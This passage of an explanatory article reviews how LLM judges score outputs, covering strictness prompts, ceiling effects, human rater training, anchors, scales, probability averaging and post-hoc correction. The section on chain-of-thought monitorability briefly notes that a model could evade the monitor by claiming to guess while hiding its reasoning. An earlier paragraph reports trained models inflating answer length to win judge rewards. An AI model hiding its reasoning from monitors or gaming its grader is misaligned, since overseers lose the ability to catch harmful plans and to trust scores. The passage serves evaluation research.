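A grader that gives high scores too easily causes a different problem. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small model with five different judges, using the same rubrics. Their paper is also called *Judging the Judges* but is unrelated to Thakur and colleagues' trivia study. On a set of medical questions, the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. The judges differed in more than severity, so these results don't show how much strictness contributed.

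Training with several of the judges also made the model's answers much longer. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97% of its medical answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters, up from 4% before training. With GPT-4o-mini, the average answer grew from 1,610 characters to 3,869. Adding a length penalty reduced the average to 1,815, and the score on the medical questions rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. The penalty worked because it targeted the length that the judge was rewarding, which a general instruction to be strict might not have done.

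### Rating chains of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It can help people oversee the model, since they may spot a harmful plan in it before the model carries it out. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose tracking whether this reasoning stays readable. Their judge gives two scores from 0 to 4. *Legibility* measures whether a person can follow the text, and *coverage* measures whether it contains all the reasoning someone would need to reach the answer.

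The prompt defines every score. For coverage, a 4 means all the necessary reasoning is there, a 3 means most of it is, and a 2 means several important steps are missing. The prompt also includes scored examples about finding the longest side of a right triangle. A chain that starts from $\sqrt{25}$ gets a 2 for coverage because it skips how the model got there. The prompt has no instruction to be strict or to keep 4s rare, but some of the criteria are demanding. For example, perfectly clear reasoning in German gets a 0 for legibility if the question was in English.

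The researchers scored five models on difficult questions, using only correct answers so that a model's confusion wouldn't affect the result. The table gives average scores as percentages of the maximum, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and then with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.81 → 99.72 | 99.38 → 99.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.94 → 99.89 | 97.89 → 98.00 |
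| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.71 → 99.59 | 96.71 → 96.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.20 → 97.84 | 98.14 → 96.95 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.33 → 93.61 | 95.27 → 94.04 |

This is nearly a complete ceiling effect. Each lost point lowers a chain's score by 25 percentage points, so a legibility average of 99.81% means fewer than 1% of the chains lost any points. Coverage scores are a little further from the ceiling, since up to 19% of Qwen3's chains may have lost a point.

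To test whether the judge was giving 4s to everything, Emmons and colleagues damaged the chains of thought. Legibility fell to between 0 and 50% when they encoded the text, replaced words with nonsense or switched languages every few words. When they removed paragraphs or an important step, coverage fell, but legibility often stayed high. The judge could therefore detect serious damage and distinguish illegible text from missing content. This is good evidence that the original high scores were largely deserved, but it doesn't show that the judge would notice a slight decline. A smaller set of handmade examples is weaker evidence, because the researchers revised the prompt until the judge gave the scores they expected.

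The researchers also wanted to avoid false alarms, because developers stop trusting warnings that are often wrong and may ignore the next one. For this reason, a chain gets full coverage on a multiple-choice question if the model says that it guessed. A model could exploit this by claiming to guess while hiding its reasoning, but the researchers accept that risk and leave deliberate evasion to other tests.

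One argument for using a stricter judge here is that a ceiling hides small changes. Suppose the judge's underlying assessments of the chains are normally distributed, and its threshold for a 4 is three standard deviations below the average. If the chains then get worse by half a standard deviation, the share of 4s barely moves. If a stricter judge's threshold is at the average, the same decline makes the share drop sharply.

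| Cut-point for a 4 | Share of 4s at first | If the chains get worse | If the judge gets stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the average | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| At the average | 50% | 31% | 31% |

With 1,000 chains before and after, the drop in the first row could easily be chance, but the drop in the second could not. The strict judge is more sensitive to real decline, but also to changes in its own strictness, as the last column shows. If the chains stay the same and an update moves the judge's cut-point by half a standard deviation, its scores fall exactly as much as if the chains had got worse.

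For tracking change over time, keeping the judge's severity constant matters more than how severe it is. This is an inference from the threshold picture, since Emmons and colleagues didn't test a strict version of their prompt. When they replaced Pro with Flash as the judge, Qwen3's legibility score fell by 3.7 points, more than the gap between the best and worst models under Pro. A developer who switched judges between two releases could have mistaken such a drop for a real decline.

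Telling the judge to keep 4s rare would make the mistake much larger. If a developer added that instruction this year and half of the 4s became 3s, an average of 99.8% would fall to about 87% with no change in the chains. The drop might also differ between models, as the large fall in GPT-OSS's coherence score under Overton's harsh prompt suggests. Using the instruction from the beginning would avoid a false decline, but the judge would then mark half of the chains as having missing or hard-to-follow reasoning, even though most may be perfectly clear. If the chains are equally clear, the judge would have to separate them by something other than clarity.

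## Other ways to make scores informative

Long before anyone used language models as judges, supervisors tended to rate most of their staff highly, and psychologists designed training to stop them. Some trainers warned raters about leniency, much as a strictness instruction does. Others used shared examples to teach raters what each score means, which has worked better.

### Warnings and shared examples for human raters

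Psychologists call these warnings rater error training. They mainly cover leniency and halo, the tendency to let a general impression of someone influence the score for every quality. For decades, researchers assumed that raters who made fewer of these errors would be more accurate, but few tested this.

Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, reviews an experiment by Bernardin and Pence (1980) that measured how accurately raters scored after being warned about common rating errors. These raters gave lower scores and varied them more from one quality to another, but their scores were less accurate than those of untrained raters. Bernardin and Pence suggested that the raters had only learned what a respectable set of scores looks like. They also questioned whether high scores were a mistake. Companies hire selectively and weak workers tend to leave,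 so most of the remaining staff may be good. Similarly, a judge prompt with the instruction that top scores should be rare doesn't allow for the possibility that most of the outputs are good.

Another group in that experiment received frame-of-reference training, which is meant to give all raters the same standard. They discussed examples of good, average and poor work for each quality. They were more accurate than the raters who got warnings, but no more accurate than the untrained raters. Their training did not include the practice ratings and feedback that later versions added.

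In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) made a cleaner comparison. She randomly assigned 108 students to warnings, shared standards, both or neither. Each course lasted 90 minutes and used the same two practice videos and seven-point scales. The students then rated six videos of managers talking to a problem employee, and Pulakos compared their scores with the average scores of 14 experts. The correlations below are converted from the transformed values in her thesis.

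| Training | Average score, compared with experts | Typical distance from experts' scores | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.27 | 1.33 | 0.68 |
| Warnings | +0.38 | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| Shared standards | −0.01 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Both | −0.03 | 1.06 | 0.77 |

The course on shared standards removed leniency, although it didn't discuss leniency as an error, while the warnings didn't reduce it. The course also improved the correlation, which shifting all scores by the same amount can't do.

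Unlike Bernardin and Pence, Pulakos found that raters who got warnings ranked the managers somewhat more accurately than untrained raters did, though this may be due to their practice with the scales rather than the warnings. Adding warnings to the shared standards lowered the correlation from 0.84 to 0.77. Several students who took the combined course said they had deliberately spread out their scores to "avoid the errors", when they would have preferred to give more uniform ones. However, the combined course also fit twice as much material into the same 90 minutes.

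The shared standards improved accuracy on only three of the five qualities. Pulakos suggests this is because the scales described those three more concretely. For example, a manager who earns a 7 for developing an employee sets specific dates to discuss progress, whereas one who earns a 7 for rapport is "warm and supportive", which leaves more room for opinion.

Later reviews support the general pattern. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989) combined ten studies with 1,096 participants and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between measures of error, such as leniency and halo, and measures of accuracy. A rater's apparent leniency is therefore almost useless for judging their accuracy. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) found that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy, based on a meta-analysis of more than four times as many studies as its 1994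 predecessor, *Rater training for performance appraisal*.

The training may also affect some scores more than others. In *Beyond rating accuracy*, Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024) pooled four studies with 471 students and found that the training helped most with recognizing weak performance. A general request for harshness doesn't target weak performance specifically. However, the students rated only two videos, one of a strong candidate and one of a weak one.

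There are two reasons for caution in applying this research to LLM judges. First, these studies measure accuracy as agreement with experts, and the training teaches raters to score as experts do, so some of the improvement is a closer match to one group's standard. Second, people who rate a video have to remember what they saw, and a clear set of categories makes that easier. A language model has the whole answer in its context, so it may benefit less.

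### Score anchors and reference answers

An LLM judge's prompt can include score anchors, which are descriptions or examples that fix what a particular score means. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) added an example of a 4-point answer to a judge's prompt and found that the scores of unrelated answers shifted.

In one study, five models scored answers from 1 to 5, with and without a reference answer in the prompt. Each reference had a label giving the score it deserved. Two of the benchmarks came with human scores and full-mark references. To create the weaker references, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o took turns writing an answer to fit a given score and checking that it did.

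Including a full-mark reference changed between 35% and 49% of scores, depending on the judge and benchmark, and consistently gave some of the best correlations with human scores. GPT-4o's Spearman correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.60 on one benchmark and from 0.55 to 0.63 on the other. The higher figures also used a majority vote over three runs, which may account for part of the gain.

The first of those gains is less impressive than it looks, because just listing the rubric's score descriptions in random order raised GPT-4o's correlation on the same benchmark to 0.59. On the second benchmark, no change of layout raised the correlation above 0.58, so the reference answer probably helped there.

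References with scores from 1 to 4 were riskier, because DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models tended to give other answers a score close to the reference's. The apparent conflict with the research on human raters may arise because those raters learned from examples of good, average and poor work, while Li, Dou and colleagues showed the judge one reference at a time. A complete set, with one example for each score, might not pull the scores towards any one number, though they didn't test this.

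Showing the judge an example of a full-mark answer can raise or lower the standard for a 5 without implying how many answers will meet it. The main drawback is that someone has to write a good answer to every question. The judge may also mark down equally good answers that take a different approach, so the prompt should explicitly allow for them.

### The choice of scale

Changing the scale costs nothing to set up. For 150 items in their study of grading scales, 25 from each of six benchmarks, Li and colleagues compared the average score from six language models with the average from 12 graduate students. These are some of the intraclass correlations:

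| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| News summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Chat answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0-to-5 scale did best overall, but its lead over 0 to 100 is small. When each model is compared with the human average, the mean agreement is 0.73 for 0 to 5, 0.70 for 0 to 10 and 0.72 for 0 to 100. The type of task mattered far more than the scale. The best scale also depended on the task, though 25 items per benchmark are too few to say much about any one benchmark.

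People and models could give fractional scores on all three scales, so the study doesn't support the conclusion that judges do better with fewer options. It also doesn't show that judges discriminate better on a scale of 0 to 5, because the intraclass correlation depends on severity as well as on discrimination.

A scale of 0 to 5 is a reasonable choice for an evaluator starting from scratch, but if an evaluator already has a year of scores out of 10, a small gain in agreement may not be worth losing the comparison with those scores.

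### Averaging over the judge's probabilities

Judges usually write only their most probable score, which hides small differences between answers. An evaluator with access to the probabilities of all the scores can calculate an average instead:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_k k\,p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of score $k$. In this invented example, the judge writes a 5 for both answers, but the averages differ:

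| Answer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Judge writes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 15% | 30% | 45% | 5 | 4.10 |
| B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 5 | 3.80 |

Evaluators who ask for rare top scores often want to separate answers that would otherwise all get full marks. They can do this with the average, without asking the judge to change its standard.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested the method on pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. It used four judges in several ways, including having them score each answer separately from 1 to 9. In 92 of 120 comparisons, the average score matched people's choice more often than the most probable score did. When GPT-4o scored answers separately and wrote no reasoning, averaging raised its accuracy on the larger set of 2,985 pairs from 84% to 88%.

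Nearly all of that gain came from ties. GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs, and each tie counted as half right. On those pairs, the average favoured the better answer 72% of the time. Getting 72% instead of 50% on 17% of pairs adds 3.7 points. Offering more scores didn't reduce ties, since GPT-4o's most probable scores still tied in 20% of pairs on a scale of 1 to 99.

Wang and colleagues also tried a cautious version, which lowers the average when the judge gives substantial probability to much worse scores. It subtracts

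$$\sigma_- = \sqrt{E[\max(\bar{s}-X,\,0)^2]}$$

where $X$ is a score drawn from the judge's probabilities. Answer A falls from 4.10 to 3.31 and answer B from 3.80 to 2.92, so the gap between them widens from 0.30 to 0.39. This is much like the rule "if uncertain, lower the score", except that the evaluator applies it with arithmetic and the judge doesn't have to recognize its own doubt. It raised accuracy on the larger set by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B. On the other set of pairs, it made almost no difference.

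Asking the judge for an explanation before the score can undo the benefit of averaging. When GPT-4o wrote a short explanation first, the standard deviation of its score probabilities fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the scale of 1 to 9. A likely reason is that the explanation settles on one reading of the answer. Before writing, the judge might give similar probabilities to "clear and complete" and "skips a step". Once it has written "skips a step", a high score becomes improbable, and the score probabilities no longer reflect the earlier uncertainty.

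Explanations reduced accuracy a lot for the smaller model and slightly for the larger one. Llama's average score identified the better answer in 79.3% of pairs without an explanation and 72.7% with one, while GPT-4o's figures were 88.0% and 87.4%. But when the smaller models compared two answers directly instead of scoring each one, they often did much worse without explanations.

All four judges date from 2024, and many newer models reason before they answer by default. An evaluator could have such a model grade each answer several times and average the scores, which recovers some of the spread but multiplies the cost. Some providers also don't reveal the probabilities that the one-call method requires.

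Averages aren't directly comparable with ordinary scores. An answer gets an average of 5 only if the judge is certain, so averages at the top of the scale are lower than the scores they replace. With a pass mark of 4.5, both answers in the example would pass under the usual method and fail under the average. Anyone who switches methods has to set the pass mark again.

### Correcting scores after grading

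If a judge is simply too harsh or too generous, an evaluator can leave the prompt alone and correct the judge's scores by subtracting their average offset (the judge's score minus the human score), as Sunkavalli did for the essay judges. Estimating the offset doesn't take many human scores. In Song and colleagues' essay study, the differences between the strict judges' scores and the human scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The estimated offset would therefore have a margin of error of about 0.12 points with 100 human-scored essays and about 0.24 with 25, which is still small compared with the strict judges' offset of 0.75.

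Subtracting a judge's average error works badly when the judge's severity depends on quality. A judge that scores weak essays one point too high and strong essays one point too low can have an average error of zero, so subtracting it changes nothing even though every score is wrong. Estimating a separate correction for each score the judge gives solves this, but it takes more labels.

For accept-or-reject verdicts, the correction uses the judge's two error rates. Let TPR be the share of right answers the judge accepts and TNR the share of wrong answers it rejects. Rearranging the formula from Jain and colleagues' regression gives the true pass rate, $p$, from the observed one:

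$$p = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{TNR} - 1}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It also removes the difference between the lenient and strict judges who were equally accurate but reported very different pass rates:

| Judge | TPR | TNR | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 98% | 80% | 66.8% | 0.468 / 0.78 = 60% |
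| Strict | 88% | 95% | 54.8% | 0.498 / 0.83 = 60% |

Both corrected figures match the true pass rate, so with known error rates, the choice between these two judges hardly matters for the total.

The formula's accuracy depends on how accurately the error rates are estimated. Suppose the evaluator estimates the strict judge's TNR from 40 wrong answers. The judge will reject 38 of them on average, but if it happens to reject 36, the estimated TNR is 90% and the corrected pass rate is 57%.

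The error rates may also change from one set of answers to another. A better model's wrong answers can be more convincing, so a judge may catch fewer of them. If 60% of a new model's answers were right, and the lenient judge's TNR fell from 80% to 60% on those answers, it would report a pass rate of 74.8%. With the old TNR, the formula would give 70% instead of the true 60%. The labelled answers should therefore come from the model under test, or at least a very similar one.

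A judge that can barely tell right from wrong causes the worst trouble, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. The typical judge of programming feedback accepted 96% of valid comments and rejected 25% of invalid ones, so the divisor is only 0.21. An error of one point in its observed pass rate becomes an error of nearly five points after correction. For a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the divisor is zero and there is no answer at all. (The result can also be impossible. If the strict judge passed only 3% of a set, the corrected rate would be about −2%.)

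Neither correction helps if a judge is rewarding the wrong thing, such as length. Adding judges may not help either, because they may all prefer longer answers. Shin and Sala (2026) prove in *VoirDire* that, in a simple model, you can't tell from the judges' scores alone whether they agree because of quality or because of some shared preference.

One method is to rewrite some of the answers so that only a surface feature changes, such as length or formatting, and have the same judges score both versions. Apart from random variation, any difference between the scores should come from that feature. The method then reduces the part of the scores that responds to such changes and gives less weight to the judges most affected.

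Shin and Sala compared this method with other ways of combining the scores of 11 small open-weight judges. Compared with the best alternative, it reduced the average error by 26.8% on a set of Yelp reviews, but by only 2.5% to 5% on the other five sets. It needs some human labels to choose its settings, and it can't correct for a preference that nobody thought to vary. If a rewrite accidentally makes an answer worse, the method will treat the justified drop in score as bias.

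### Testing a strictness instruction

An evaluator who is considering a strictness instruction can test it on one set of human-labelled answers. About 200 would be a practical start, ideally from the systems that the judge will grade and with a wide range of quality. The judge grades the whole set four times:

1. with the neutral prompt;
2. with the neutral prompt again;
3. with the neutral prompt and a harmless change, such as listing the rubric from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5;
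4. with the strictness instruction added and nothing else changed.

The second and third runs show how much the scores change for no good reason. In the experiments by Li, Dou and colleagues, reversing the rubric changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores on one benchmark and 46% of Qwen3-8B's. A strict prompt that changes a quarter of the scores may therefore have no more effect than any other edit.

Li, Dou and colleagues measured score changes in two ways. The flip rate is the share of scores that changed, and the mean absolute deviation is the average size of the change, ignoring direction. Comparing the mean absolute deviation with the change in the mean shows whether the scores moved in the same direction. If the mean fell by 0.5 and the mean absolute deviation is also 0.5, no score went up. If the mean fell by only 0.1 and the deviation is 0.5, many scores rose while others fell, and the instruction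 has changed what the judge rewards.

The next comparisons are with the human labels. In this invented example, people considered 120 of the 200 answers good and 80 seriously flawed. The last two columns show possible results for a strict prompt.

| | Neutral | Strict: judge is only harsher | Strict: judge finds more flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Spearman correlation with people | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
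| Flawed answers rejected | 48 of 80 | 64 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Good answers rejected | 12 of 120 | 29 of 120 | 12 of 120 |
| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Rejections that name a real flaw | 47 of 60 | 49 of 93 | 63 of 76 |

The mean score falls in both strict columns, and each strict judge catches 16 more flawed answers than the neutral one. The two strict judges differ in the good answers they reject and the reasons they state, so an evaluator who looked only at the mean and the flawed answers would think the instruction had worked equally well in both cases.

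Someone who doesn't know which prompt produced the reasons should check them by sorting them into serious, minor and invented flaws. The most informative reasons are those for answers rejected under the strict prompt but accepted under the neutral one. In the example, the harsher judge rejects 33 more answers than the neutral judge but names a real flaw in only 2 more. The judge that finds more flaws rejects 16 more answers than the neutral judge and names a real flaw in 16 more.

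The correlation needs more care than the other rows. With 200 answers, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05, and no judge's correlation in Song and colleagues' study changed by more than that under the strict prompt. A small difference could therefore easily be chance, although comparing the two prompts on the same answers makes the test somewhat more sensitive. The correlation can also rise just because the strict prompt broke up a large group of 5s. To check this, the evaluator can average over the judge's probabilities under both prompts. If the strict prompt's advantage then disappears, the prompt was only separating ties, which the evaluator could have done with the neutral prompt.

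The strict judge's scores should also be closer to human scores than those of a neutral judge corrected for severity. To test this, the evaluator can use half of the labelled answers to estimate the neutral judge's average difference from the human scores, subtract that difference from its scores on the other half, and compare both judges with the human scores there. If the corrected neutral scores are just as close, the strict instruction provides no benefit beyond that correction.

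If a strict prompt reduces false passes but adds false fails, without improving sensitivity, it may still be worth using where a false pass does much more harm than a false fail, such as when a person will review every rejection anyway. The result applies only to the model and task tested, so a new judge model needs a new test.
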